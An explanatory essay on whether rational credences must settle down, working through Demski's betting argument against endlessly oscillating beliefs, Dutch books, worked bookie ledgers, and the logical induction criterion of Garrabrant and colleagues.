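# Must rational credences settle down? The betting argument against beliefs that oscillate forever

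## What does it mean for beliefs to converge, and what can bets show about them?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Much of the theory of rational credence concerns which credences a person can sensibly hold together at a single moment. Another part concerns how credences should change, and its best-known rule, conditionalization, covers how to respond to one new piece of evidence. The question here is whether someone who thinks about one proposition forever does anything irrational if her credence in it keeps rising and falling by sizeable amounts.

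Abram Demski argues in *Radical Probabilism* (2020) that rational credences must settle down. On his view, no single change of mind shows that a person is irrational, however large it is, unless it raises a credence from exactly 0. But a person whose credence never settles down is irrational, because a bettor can buy bets from her when her credence is low, sell them back to her when it is high, and repeat this forever. The argument comes from logical induction, a market-based theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical statements that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). Demski applied it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that rational belief change need not come from learning anything for certain. Skyrms also discusses convergence in this setting in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (online 2022).

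### Credences as prices

The argument treats a credence as a price. Write φ for any proposition, and let a share in φ be a ticket worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A person with credence 0.40 in φ values a share at 40 cents and will buy or sell one at that price. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the 1920s and 1930s. De Finetti defined your degree of belief in an event as the price at which you would buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event occurs, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.

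Take φ to be the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A mathematician has credence 0.40 in it, and a bookie buys one share from her for 40 cents. (In this literature the bookie is the person who bets against the agent, whereas at a racetrack, as Hájek remarks in *Dutch Book Arguments*, the bookie posts the odds.) Then someone proves a new theorem about the gaps between primes, and her credence rises to 0.70. The bookie offers the share back, and she pays 70 cents for it. She is now 30 cents poorer whether the conjecture is true or false, because no bet on it remains between them. By selling the share back, a bettor can collect his profit without waiting for a proof or refutation, which may never come.

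Real people may refuse to bet at all, or ask more for a share than they would pay for one. If an agent sells a share at 45 cents but would pay only 35 for one, the bookie can't profit by selling it back to her until her prices have risen by more than ten cents. Dollars are also a poor measure of value for someone who, in Hájek's example, needs exactly one dollar to catch the bus home. The usual remedy is to assume that the agent has a single price for buying and selling each share, measure winnings in units that are each worth the same to her, and treat the price she considers fair as her credence, whether or not she ever trades at it. The argument about oscillation makes these assumptions.

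### Dutch books at one moment and over time

The classic betting arguments concern credences that a person holds at the same time. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in φ and also 0.6 in not-φ. A bookie sells her a share in each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one share will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents either way. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookie would instead buy both shares from her for 80 cents and collect $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Each bet is acceptable to the agent at her own prices, but together they lose her money however things turn out. Even a small error is enough. William Talbott (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, uses credences of 0.51 and 0.51, which lose the agent 2 cents.

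The bookie needs to know only the agent's two prices, and she could find the fault herself by adding them up. A share in φ and a share in not-φ together always pay a dollar, so she has valued a dollar at $1.20. On one influential reading, which Hájek traces to Ramsey, this double valuation is the real defect and the lost money only illustrates it. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved that no Dutch book of this kind exists against prices that obey the laws of probability. Hájek stresses that the argument needs their result, because if everyone were open to a sure loss whatever their credences, the threat of one would give nobody a reason to change.

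When bets can be made on different days, a sure loss is much easier to produce but much harder to interpret. Alexander Pruss (2012) describes someone whose credence in a proposition rises from 1/4 today to 3/4 tomorrow as she updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule. She will sell four shares in the proposition today at 25 cents each and buy four tomorrow at 75 cents each, losing $2 whether or not the proposition is true. Pruss at first took this for a Dutch book, but later called that careless.

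It was careless because the loss depends on a bookie who happened to buy before a rise, and he can't tell from today's price that a rise is coming. Suppose the evidence had one chance in three of raising her credence to 3/4 and two chances in three of lowering it to 0. These average to 1/4, her credence today. A bookie who spends $1 on four shares then gains $2 one time in three and loses his $1 two times in three. His average gain is zero, so she has offered him a fair gamble.

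A Dutch book over time takes more than that. It takes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, a procedure for placing the bets that is available at the outset and guarantees the profit. Talbott works through a case with two propositions, S and T. The agent has credence 1/5 in T, and credence 1/2 in S on the supposition that T is true. She is about to learn whether T is true, and she knows that if it is, she will move to 0.6 in S, although her own conditional credence recommends 0.5. The bookie proceeds as follows:

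1. He sells her, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if T is true.
2. He buys from her, for 50 cents, a share in S, on the understanding that he gets his money back and the trade lapses if T is false.
3. If T turns out to be true, he sells her a share in S for 60 cents.

If T is false, she loses the 2 cents she paid for the ticket. If T is true, she makes 8 cents on the ticket and loses 10 cents on the shares in S, for a net loss of 2 cents whether or not S is true. The bookie can plan all of this on day one because he knows what her later price will be, and it differs from a price she has already quoted.

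Ordinary learning resembles Pruss's case, not Talbott's. Hájek considers it clearly permissible to revise one's prices when one knows that the world has changed since one posted them. Endless oscillation is harder to classify because it resembles both cases. Each swing, taken alone, may be as innocent as the move from 1/4 to 3/4, and the bookie may not know when the next will come. But if he knows there will always be another, he can wait for it and collect repeatedly. That makes the agent a money pump, someone who accepts a cycle of exchanges, pays each time round, and is then willing to repeat it. Hájek's standard illustration is a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who pays a small fee for each trade to a preferred item.

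### When a credence has a limit

Let Pₙ(φ) be the agent's credence in a proposition φ on day n. Her credence converges if there is a number L, the limit, such that for every margin, however small, Pₙ(φ) stays within that margin of L from some day onwards. The limit can be any number from 0 to 1, such as 0.3.

The convergence requirement applies to an agent's credence in a fixed proposition φ. A weather forecaster whose probability of rain moves between 10% and 90% for her whole career doesn't violate it, because "it will rain on Tuesday" and "it will rain on Wednesday" are different propositions. No finite record violates it either, since a credence can swing wildly for a million days and still converge by settling permanently at 0.3. An agent's credences in different propositions may also settle at very different times, so that on any given day some are still moving a good deal.

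In this argument, a credence oscillates around p if, for some ε above 0, it is below p − ε infinitely often and above p + ε infinitely often. Demski asserts in a single line of the proof that a credence must converge if it does not oscillate around any p. The whole argument depends on this claim, so it needs a fuller explanation.

For each day n, let lₙ be the greatest lower bound of all the credences from that day on, and let uₙ be their least upper bound. As n grows, the early credences drop out, so lₙ never falls and uₙ never rises. Both stay between 0 and 1, so lₙ approaches a limit l, called the lower limit, and uₙ approaches a limit u, called the upper limit.

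- Suppose l = u. The credence on day n lies between lₙ and uₙ, which close in on the same number, so the credence converges to that number.
- Suppose instead that we start from a credence that converges to L. From some day on, all later credences lie within any chosen margin of L, and therefore lₙ and uₙ do too. So l = u = L.

A credence therefore lacks a limit exactly when l < u. In that case there is a gap between the two numbers, and since every gap contains rational numbers (fractions), we can choose a rational p and a rational ε above 0 such that

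l < p − ε < p + ε < u.

For example, if l is 0.3 and u is 0.6, we can choose p = 0.45 and ε = 0.1, which gives the levels 0.35 and 0.55. The credence must fall below 0.35 infinitely often, because otherwise lₙ would eventually be at least 0.35 and l could not be 0.3. Similarly, the credence must exceed 0.55 infinitely often, because otherwise u could not be 0.6.

This reasoning depends on credences lying between 0 and 1. A sequence of unrestricted numbers can fail to converge by growing forever without ever falling, so a bettor waiting for it to fall would wait forever. A sequence of credences cannot fail to converge in this way. Choosing rational numbers for the two price levels also helps, because someone can then write them exactly in a finite set of trading instructions.

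An agent's credence can cross 1/2 every day forever and still converge to 1/2. For example, her credences might be 0.7, 0.4, 0.55, 0.475, 0.5125 and so on, with the distance from 1/2 halving each day. She does not oscillate around 1/2 in the sense just defined, because for any ε > 0, her credence eventually stays within ε of 1/2. A bookie who bought one share at each low and sold it at the next high would make 15 cents on the first rise and less than 4 cents on the second, and his total would never reach 20 cents.

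An agent can lose without limit even if her credence converges. Suppose it alternates above and below 1/2 at a distance proportional to 1/n. It converges to 1/2, but the bookie's gains grow without limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. So convergence is at most necessary for avoiding unlimited loss. Demski argues that failing to converge leads to such a loss, but does not claim that converging prevents it.

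### Settling, truth and agreement

A credence can settle without settling on the truth. If φ is true, a person whose credence in it approaches 0.2 meets the requirement to converge just as fully as someone whose credence approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also want a good reasoner to assign 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction in the limit, but this leaves open what to think about a statement that nobody can prove or refute.

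Convergence is also different from agreement between people. If one person's credence settles at 0.2 and her neighbor's settles at 0.8, both have converged. Two people who share every credence might swing together between 0.3 and 0.7 forever and never converge. Probability theorists study agreement as "merging of opinions", and the classic theorem is by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If everyone settled on the truth, they would all agree, but the betting argument supports only the requirement that each person's credences settle, which guarantees neither agreement nor truth.

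Demski still sees a kind of objectivity in convergence, because a reasoner's credences must approach a limit even if her individual changes of mind look arbitrary from outside. This objectivity is rather thin, since the limit may be peculiar to her.

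## How does a bookie profit from a credence that never settles?

Suppose an agent's credence in φ oscillates around p by more than some margin ε. Whenever the bookie has no share in φ, he waits until her credence is below p − ε and buys one share from her at that price. He then holds it until her credence is above p + ε and sells it back to her.

The bookie pays less than p − ε and receives more than p + ε, so he earns more than 2ε from each completed cycle. Probability theorists call a completed rise from a or below to b or above, where a < b, an upcrossing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same trade, buying one share at or below a and selling it at or above b, to prove a classic lemma about the expected number of upcrossings in the price of a fair gamble.

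### A ledger for five days

Let p be 0.5 and ε be 0.1. The bookie then buys below 40 cents and sells above 60 cents. He starts with no money and borrows what he needs without interest. The agent's credence is 0.38 at first, then 0.62, 0.35, 0.66 and 0.39.

| Day | Credence | Bookie's trade | Cash afterwards | Worth if φ is true | Worth if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | buys a share | −$0.38 | $0.62 | −$0.38 |
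| 2 | 0.62 | sells it back | $0.24 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| 3 | 0.35 | buys a share | −$0.11 | $0.89 | −$0.11 |
| 4 | 0.66 | sells it back | $0.55 | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| 5 | 0.39 | buys a share | $0.16 | $1.16 | $0.16 |

The bookie earns 24 cents on the first cycle and 31 on the second. He then buys a third share for 39 cents, which leaves him with 16 cents in cash and one share. If someone then proves φ, the share pays $1 and he finishes with $1.16. If someone refutes φ, he finishes with 16 cents.

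If nobody ever decides φ, the share never pays out, and the bookie can turn it into money only by selling it to the agent. At her day 5 price, he would get 39 cents for it, bringing his total to 55 cents. If we count the share as worth nothing, he still has 16 cents.

The undecided case matters most for the argument, because an agent who accepts proofs will move her credence to 1 or 0 once φ is proved or refuted, and keep it there. Her credence can swing forever only if φ is never proved or refuted. The bookie's unlimited profit must therefore come from reselling shares, and each completed cycle of buying and reselling leaves him with more cash and no share.

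His limit of one share also matters. If he bought another on every day that the credence was below 0.40, a credence that stayed at 0.39 forever would cost him 39 cents a day and never give him a chance to sell. With a single share, a further fall does him no lasting harm if the credence later recovers. If it drops from 0.38 to 0.10 after he buys, his share loses 28 cents of its resale value, but he keeps it, and when the credence next passes 0.60 he makes the same profit he would have made without the drop.

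A second bookie could make the trade in reverse, selling the agent a share when her credence is above 0.60 and buying it back when it is below 0.40. On the same five days, he would sell at 62 cents, buy back at 35, sell at 66 and buy back at 39, earning 54 cents and ending with no open position.

### Why the agent accepts every trade

On day 1 the agent receives 38 cents and promises to pay $1 if φ is true. Her credence in φ is 0.38, so she sees a 0.38 chance of losing 62 cents and a 0.62 chance of gaining 38 cents, which balance exactly. On day 2 her credence is 0.62, and she pays 62 cents to buy the share back. She now sees a 0.62 chance of gaining 38 cents and a 0.38 chance of losing 62 cents, which also balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bets in an ordinary Dutch book are likewise fair by the agent's own credences.

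Although every trade is fair, she loses 24 cents between the trades. When she wakes on day 2, before the bookie offers her anything, she has 38 cents in cash and owes a share that she now values at 62 cents, so by her own reckoning she is already 24 cents down. Buying the share back only turns this loss on paper into a loss of cash.

Her credence then falls from 0.62 to 0.35, but she gains nothing from the fall because she bought the share back on day 2. Under the bookie's rule, she owes him a share whenever her credence rises from the low level to the high one, and owes him nothing as it falls back. If she owed him one share throughout, her gains and losses on paper would largely cancel as her credence rose and fell.

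These calculations use only her credence in φ on the day of each trade. If she had been sure on day 1 that her credence would soon pass 0.60, she would have had good reason not to sell at 38 cents.

### Paying to cancel a bet

Demski's version of the argument in *Radical Probabilism* uses a bet and a fee instead of two share trades. When the agent's credence is below p − ε, the bookie bets on φ at odds of p:(1 − p). He puts up p dollars, she puts up 1 − p, and the winner takes the dollar. When her credence is above p + ε, he offers to cancel the bet for a small fee. Then he waits for her credence to fall below p − ε and starts again.

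This is the share trade with the payment postponed. The bookie gains 1 − p if φ is true and loses p if φ is false, as if he had bought a share for p dollars. Cancelling the bet for a fee f is equivalent to selling that share back for p + f. Either way, he makes f dollars and has no remaining stake in φ.

How large can the fee be? Let q be the agent's credence when he offers to cancel. She expects to lose 1 − p with probability q and to gain p with probability 1 − q, so the bet is worth

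p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

to her. This is negative, because q is above p + ε. She will be glad to pay any fee smaller than q − p, and q − p is more than ε. A fee of exactly ε is therefore always acceptable to her.

In the ledger, p is 0.5 and the bet is at even odds. The agent would pay up to 12 cents to cancel on day 2 and up to 16 cents on day 4, or 28 cents in all. The bookie who traded shares at her exact prices made 55 cents over the same two cycles. The bookie who bets at even odds makes 27 cents less because he in effect paid 50 cents each for shares that she valued at 38 and 35 cents. He also risks more, since he loses 50 cents if φ is refuted while a bet is open.

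In return, the bookie gets an agent who wants to make each deal. An agent who trades at exactly her own price is indifferent, so she might say she has no reason to trade. In Demski's version, the agent expects to gain when she takes the bet and again when she pays to cancel it.

A bookie who trades shares can do the same by always buying at 40 cents and selling at 60. She expects to gain from both trades, because she sells when her credence is 0.38 and buys when it is 0.62. Each cycle now earns him exactly 2ε, or 20 cents.

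### What happens if the swings stop

Demski says that the bookie is certain to earn the fee, since the agent's beliefs are sure to swing down eventually and later swing up. The swings are certain only under the proof's assumption that her credence oscillates forever. A bookie who sees only a credence of 0.38 on day 1 can't be sure that either swing will happen.

Suppose he buys a share for 38 cents and the next day someone refutes φ. Her credence goes to 0, his share is worthless, and he has lost 38 cents. Or suppose nobody decides φ and her credence stays between 0.30 and 0.50 from then on. It never passes 0.60, so his rule never tells him to sell, and he holds the share forever. (A proof of φ would do him no harm, because her credence would go to 1 and he could sell the share for a dollar.)

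His possible loss is limited, however. After m completed cycles he has made more than 2εm. If he then buys another share, it costs him less than p − ε, so even if that share turns out to be worthless, his total worth is more than

2εm − (p − ε).

Before the bookie completes the first cycle, m is 0 and he can lose at most the price of one share, which is under 40 cents in the example. After two cycles he has made more than 40 cents, enough to pay for any later share, so he can no longer end up with a loss. Narrower swings take more cycles to guarantee this, for example 25 if p is 0.5 and ε is 0.01.

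If the swings continue forever, m grows without limit, and the bookie's worth eventually exceeds any given sum, whether or not φ is true. He risks less than a dollar for this unlimited profit. His strategy is still weaker than a Dutch book, because he is certain to profit only if the oscillation continues.

### Must the bookie foresee the oscillation?

Readers often object that the bookie would have to know in advance that the agent's credence will keep swinging. The objection has some force against Demski in particular, who rejects the Dutch book argument for conditionalization because it assumes the bookie knows how the agent will update. If his own bookie had to know the agent's future credences, his argument would have a similar flaw.

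The bookie certainly doesn't need to know when the swings will come. His rule depends only on today's credence and on whether he already has a share. The next rise might take a day or ten thousand years, and he simply waits. (The argument counts his total winnings and puts no price on waiting.)

Choosing p and ε is harder. A bookie who buys below 0.40 and sells above 0.60 makes nothing from a credence that swings forever between 0.70 and 0.90, and he may be left holding a share if it swings between 0.30 and 0.50. To choose the right levels, he would seem to need to know where the credence will oscillate.

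He can avoid choosing by using every possible pair of levels at once. Whenever a credence oscillates, it does so around some rational p with some rational ε, and the rational pairs can be put in a single list. One way is to go through the denominators 3, 4, 5 and so on, and for each one write down every pair of fractions between 0 and 1 with that denominator. The list of lower and upper levels begins

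(1/3, 2/3), (1/4, 2/4), (1/4, 3/4), (2/4, 3/4), (1/5, 2/5), …

and p is the midpoint of each pair, while ε is half the distance between the two levels. Some pairs come up again later with larger denominators, which does no harm.

Now give each pair its own bookie. The first trades half a share at a time, the second a quarter, and the kth trades 2⁻ᵏ of a share. Each follows the original rule with his own two levels. The kth bookie can't lose more than 2⁻ᵏ dollars, because he never has more than one such fraction of a share at risk beyond what he has already won. All of them together can't lose more than

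1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

The levels 0.40 and 0.60 (2/5 and 3/5) are the eighth pair in the list, so the bookie from the ledger now trades 1/256 of a share. The fourth bookie, whose levels are 1/2 and 3/4, does badly on the same five days. He buys 1/16 of a share on day 1 for about 2.4 cents and never sells it, because the credence never passes 0.75. If φ is false, he loses the 2.4 cents.

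But if the credence keeps crossing 0.40 and 0.60 forever, the eighth bookie eventually makes up for all such losses. He earns more than 0.20/256 dollars per cycle, so he earns more than a dollar in 1,280 cycles. All the bookies together can lose at most a dollar, so after another 1,280 cycles the group is sure to be more than a dollar ahead, and its profit keeps growing without limit. The same reasoning works for any other pair of levels. If the credence never settles, it crosses some pair in the list infinitely often, and the bookie with that pair makes an unlimited profit, however small his fraction of a share.

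A single person can place all these bets without ever holding more than one share, since the fractions add up to one. He doesn't need to run infinitely many strategies at once. If he starts the kth bookie's strategy on day k, only finitely many are running on any day, and each misses only finitely many of the infinitely many swings by starting late.

This way of combining strategies is well established in mathematics. Shafer, Vovk and Takemura (2009), in *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability*, use it in a game in which a player called Skeptic bets on the moves of a player called World, without assuming any probability distribution over those moves. They list every interval with rational end-points, give Skeptic a buy-low, sell-high strategy for each, and add the strategies with weights of 2⁻ⁱ. Skeptic starts with one unit and never goes into debt, yet his capital is unbounded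 on every sequence of moves that violates the zero-one law. Their strategies reinvest the winnings, so the capital is multiplied at each pass. *Continuous-time trading and the emergence of probability* (2009) describes another strategy of this kind, which combines the trades implicit in the standard proof of Doob's martingale convergence theorem.

So the bookie doesn't have to foresee anything, but he is no longer guaranteed a profit. If the agent's credence settles down, the bookie's combined strategy may lose up to a dollar.

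His profit can also grow extremely slowly. Suppose the credence alternates forever between 0.500 and 0.501. The first pair in the list that fits inside this gap is 751/1501 and 752/1501, and more than 561 million pairs come before it. The bookie with these levels trades less than 1/2^(561 million) of a share. Less extreme weights would also work, since any positive fractions with a finite total will do. If the kth bookie traded 1/(k(k + 1)) of a share, for example, the fractions would still add up to 1, and this bookie would trade about 1/(3 × 10¹⁷) of a share. With either set of weights, his winnings grow without limit if the credence alternates forever.

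## How does logical induction decide which bettors count?

The buy-low, sell-high bookie has no guaranteed profit, so he has not made a Dutch book under the classical test. But that test is flawed, because anyone who has not yet deduced every consequence of the axioms she accepts can lose to a bookie who knows one more theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An agent who hasn't computed the digit might sensibly have credence 0.1 in the claim. If a share in the claim is worth a dollar when the claim is true and nothing when it is false, she will buy or sell one for 10 cents. A bookie who has computed the digit buys a share from her if it is a 7 and sells her one if it isn't. She is certain to lose, because the digit could not have been different.

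The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, so she should still be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1+1=2.

An agent with credence 0.6 in both φ and not-φ can find her mistake by adding two numbers, but to find this mistake she would have to compute 87,653 digits of π. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967) considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Computing the digit would be wasteful if it cost more than the prize. Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) adds that the bookie needs only more skill in logic and mathematics than the agent, not more factual knowledge.

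### Earlier proposals for a weaker test

Hacking proposed judging an agent by what she knows instead of by what is logically possible. The usual axioms give a sentence probability 1 if its negation is logically impossible. In Hacking's version, as Eells describes it, a sentence must have probability 1 only if the agent knows it is true. She can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to infer q from them, yet still not know q because she has never made the inference. The bookie in Hacking's version of the Dutch book argument may know no more than the agent.

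Eells thinks this is much too lenient. If the agent hasn't noticed that her credences are incoherent, no permitted bookie has noticed it either, so she counts as rational as long as she is unaware of her mistake. Someone with credence 0.6 in both φ and not-φ would count as rational if she had never added them up.

The philosopher Daniel Garber drew the line between branches of logic, holding the agent responsible for the logic of "and", "or" and "not" but excusing her from the rest. Eells objects that she would then have to recognize every truth of that simple logic, even enormously long ones, but could fail to recognize that everything red is red, because "everything" belongs to a different branch. He concludes that the line should depend on how complex the logical facts are, but he doesn't offer a way to measure their complexity.

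Garrabrant and colleagues built their theory on a weaker test. They use complexity too, but apply it to the bettor, who counts only if he can compute his bets quickly enough. They also ignore any profit that stays finite.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

In logical induction, the agent's credences form a market, which is a sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price that is a fraction from 0 to 1. The sequence must be computable, meaning that some program could work out the prices. The agent alone sets the prices and must buy or sell any number of shares at them.

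In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, one day's prices are 90 cents for a share in "1+1=2", 5 cents for a share in "1+1≠2", and 98 cents for a share in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The first two prices should add up to a dollar but don't, because a market can contain mistakes. The agent writes out her prices so that we can distinguish what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people, for example, know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but would have to count if there were thirty ones.

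A deductive process is a computable procedure that releases a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. By day n, the process has released every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to an official database.

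A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and making all the sentences released so far true. In every plausible world, exactly one of "1+1=2" and "1+1≠2" is true. But the rules don't cover what "1", "+" and "2" mean, so some plausible worlds make "1+1=2" false until the process has released enough sentences to settle it. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, it stays true in some plausible worlds and false in others forever.

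### What a trader may do

A trading strategy for day n takes the prices through day n and specifies how many shares to buy of each of finitely many sentences. A negative number means a sale. The trader pays or receives the current price for each share, and he may spend money he doesn't have and sell shares he doesn't own.

The simplest strategies use fixed numbers. In the example above, a trader buys 4 shares in "1+1=2", sells 3 in "1+1≠2" and sells 1 in Goldbach's conjecture. This costs him 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = $2.47. His net worth then depends on the world:

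| "1+1=2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Worth of his shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $3.00 | $0.53 |
| true | false | $4.00 | $1.53 |
| false | true | −$4.00 | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$3.00 | −$5.47 |

Once the process releases "1+1=2", the worlds in the last two rows are no longer plausible. The trader is then at least 53 cents ahead, whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false.

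Other strategies respond to prices. For example, φ and not-not-φ are true in the same worlds, but a careless agent may price them differently. A trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, trading more shares the further apart the prices are. If φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 50, he buys a tenth of a share in φ and sells a tenth of a share in not-not-φ. He receives one cent, and the two holdings cancel out in every plausible world.

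A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. He is efficiently computable if some program, given the number n, writes out his strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If the limit is n² steps, the program has 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000. A program that needed 2ⁿ steps would eventually exceed any such limit. The program only has to write the formula for the trades. The agent computes the prices that go into the formula, which may take her far longer.

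Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit partly because it is mathematically convenient. A stricter limit would admit fewer traders, and so allow faster but less intelligent reasoners.

### Why strategies must be continuous

The number of shares a trader buys must also be a continuous function of the prices, so that a small enough change in price changes his order only slightly. This excludes the bookie who buys a whole share when the credence is just below 0.40 and nothing when it is exactly 0.40.

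Some sentences are about their own prices. Arithmetic can describe computer programs, and a program computes the market, so there is a sentence χ that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents". If χ costs less than 50 cents, it is true and a share is worth a dollar; otherwise it is false and a share is worth nothing.

A trader who buys a share in χ at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price makes at least 50 cents whatever price the agent chooses. If he could do this with a new sentence of the same kind every time the process settled the last one, he would profit without limit from every possible market, so no reasoner could pass a test that admitted him.

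A trader whose strategy is continuous can't go from buying to selling as the price changes without reaching a price at which he doesn't trade. Suppose he buys one share at 49 cents or less and sells one at 51 cents or more. In between, his purchase shrinks steadily as the price rises, so he buys half a share at 49.5 cents and sells half a share at 50.5. At exactly 50 cents he doesn't trade, so the agent can avoid losing to him by choosing that price. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to construct a logical inductor relies on finding such prices.

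They also interpret continuity as a limit on precision, meaning that a trader can see the prices but can't react to arbitrarily small differences between them. This limit barely hinders the buy-low, sell-high bookie, because he can buy his share gradually as the price falls through a narrow band, as the trader in their convergence proof does.

### Exploitation and the criterion

Take any day n and any world W that is plausible on that day. Add up all the cash the trader has paid and received so far, and count each of his shares as worth $1 if its sentence is true in W and nothing if it is false. If Tᵢ stands for his trade on day i, this net worth is

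W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

The trader exploits the market, relative to the given deductive process, if the set of these values over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to the same process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

Suppose that "1+1=2" costs 50 cents every day forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the process first releases the sentence on day 10. After nine days he has spent $4.50, so his net worth is $4.50 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true and −$4.50 in those where it is false. On day 10 only the worlds where it is true remain plausible, and his net worth is $5. It grows by 50 cents a day after that, reaching $500 on day 1,000. His net worth never falls below −$4.50 in any plausible world and has no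 upper bound, so he exploits the market. If the proof took a million days, he would first be almost $500,000 down in some plausible worlds, but he would still exploit the market, because the lower bound can be any finite number.

A trader who bought one share a day at 50 cents in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute would not exploit the market. After n days, he would be worth n/2 dollars in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true and −n/2 dollars in those where it is false. Both kinds of world would stay plausible forever, so his possible losses would have no limit.

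The bookie who knows a digit of π is an efficiently computable trader, since his program can contain the digit. But he doesn't exploit an agent who learns from proofs. Suppose the digit is 7 and he buys one share a day for 10 cents until day 1,000, when the process releases the answer and she raises her price to a dollar. He has made 90 cents on each of 999 shares, or $899.10, and can make no more from that digit.

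A bookie with unlimited computing power is more dangerous. On day n he could bet on the 2ⁿth digit, wait for the process to settle the bet, and then bet on a new digit. If the agent gave credence 0.1 to each of these digits being a 7, he would make at least 10 cents every time and never have more than 90 cents at risk. The limit on computing time excludes him, unless someone finds a fast way to compute such remote digits. So the agent can safely keep her credence at 0.1 until she sees a proof.

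### Profit from shares that never pay out

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a trader who profits from two sentences, φ and ψ, when Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. The trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents each and 10 in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. At first, both sentences may be false in some plausible worlds, and in those he has lost $5. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", at least one sentence is true in every plausible world, so his shares are worth at least $10 and he is at least $5 ahead.

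None of his shares will ever pay out, because no proof of φ or ψ will ever appear. He still exploits the market if he can keep buying at these prices.

In the simplest case, φ is undecidable and ψ is not-φ. His purchases are then an ordinary Dutch book against an agent whose credences in φ and not-φ are 0.2 and 0.3. If he can make this Dutch book only once, he gains $5 but doesn't exploit the market. An agent can have incoherent credences for a million days and still satisfy the criterion, as long as no efficient trader can make an unlimited profit from her.

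The bookie who bets against an oscillating credence needs profits of this kind to count, because nobody ever proves or refutes φ. The last two columns of his five-day ledger show his net worth in the two kinds of plausible world.

A rise in price does not by itself increase a trader's net worth in this sense. If the price had risen to 90 cents the night after the bookie's first purchase, both of his figures for day 1 would have stayed the same. He would have to sell the share at the higher price to gain the same amount in every plausible world.

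### Unlimited profit without a guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. It is weaker because it excludes bettors who need too much computing time and disregards any profit that stays below some finite limit. But it is also stricter in one way, because it admits bettors whose profit is not guaranteed. A bookie who makes a Dutch book can show in advance that he will win, but a trader may never be able to show that he exploits a market, because that depends on an infinite sequence of prices and proofs. The trader only has to keep his possible losses within some limit while his profit grows beyond any limit.

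A trader is very unlikely to pass this test by luck. Luck on finitely many days brings only a finite profit. If a bettor starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt, his chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, and his chance of an unlimited profit is zero. So if a fixed program makes an unlimited profit while its losses stay limited, the agent has very probably missed a pattern in the prices.

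Garrabrant and colleagues defend the criterion mainly by its consequences. They designed their algorithm to be computable and to resist exploitation, then derived ten other properties that people have wanted in a good reasoner, such as calibration and the ability to learn statistical patterns. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic, though some of these properties hold only in the limit. This evidence supports the criterion as a whole better than it supports any single consequence, since a reasoner might have most of these properties without the rest.

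A reader of *Radical Probabilism* asked Demski which bookies count, and why the bettors in his convergence argument should count if they don't know that the credence will oscillate. The reader also worried that if every computable bookie counted, a much larger one could work out who the agent was and how to exploit her. Demski replied that, in the most general setting, the bookies who count are those whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time, as in logical induction. A bookie doesn't have to be certain of making money, but if he makes arbitrarily much, something is wrong with the agent's credences. Demski granted that a convergence trader may be left with a losing ticket. Such traders still force a logical inductor's credences to converge, because otherwise one of them would exploit the inductor.

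Demski gave a different answer for agents who have no uncertainty about logic. He said the right bookie for them knows the agent's present beliefs but not the outcome or her future beliefs, and that the bookie must traditionally be guaranteed a profit. Demski doesn't think this rule makes sense for agents who are uncertain about logic, because future events and beliefs might be computable from past ones, which makes it unclear what the bookie shouldn't know. But he conceded that where the traditional rule does apply, the bettors he uses to argue for convergence don't count, so convergence needs a different proof.

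## How does logical induction prove that credences converge?

Garrabrant and colleagues list convergence first among the properties of a logical inductor. They prove in Theorem 4.1.1 that for any logical inductor and any sentence φ, the daily prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), … approach a limit, whether the axioms prove φ, refute it or leave it undecided.

The proof is by contradiction. According to *e roi lemma*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, this is the general way to show that a logical inductor has some property. You suppose that it lacks the property, then design a trader that could earn unlimited money from it at limited risk. No efficiently computable trader can do that to a logical inductor, so the inductor must have the property.

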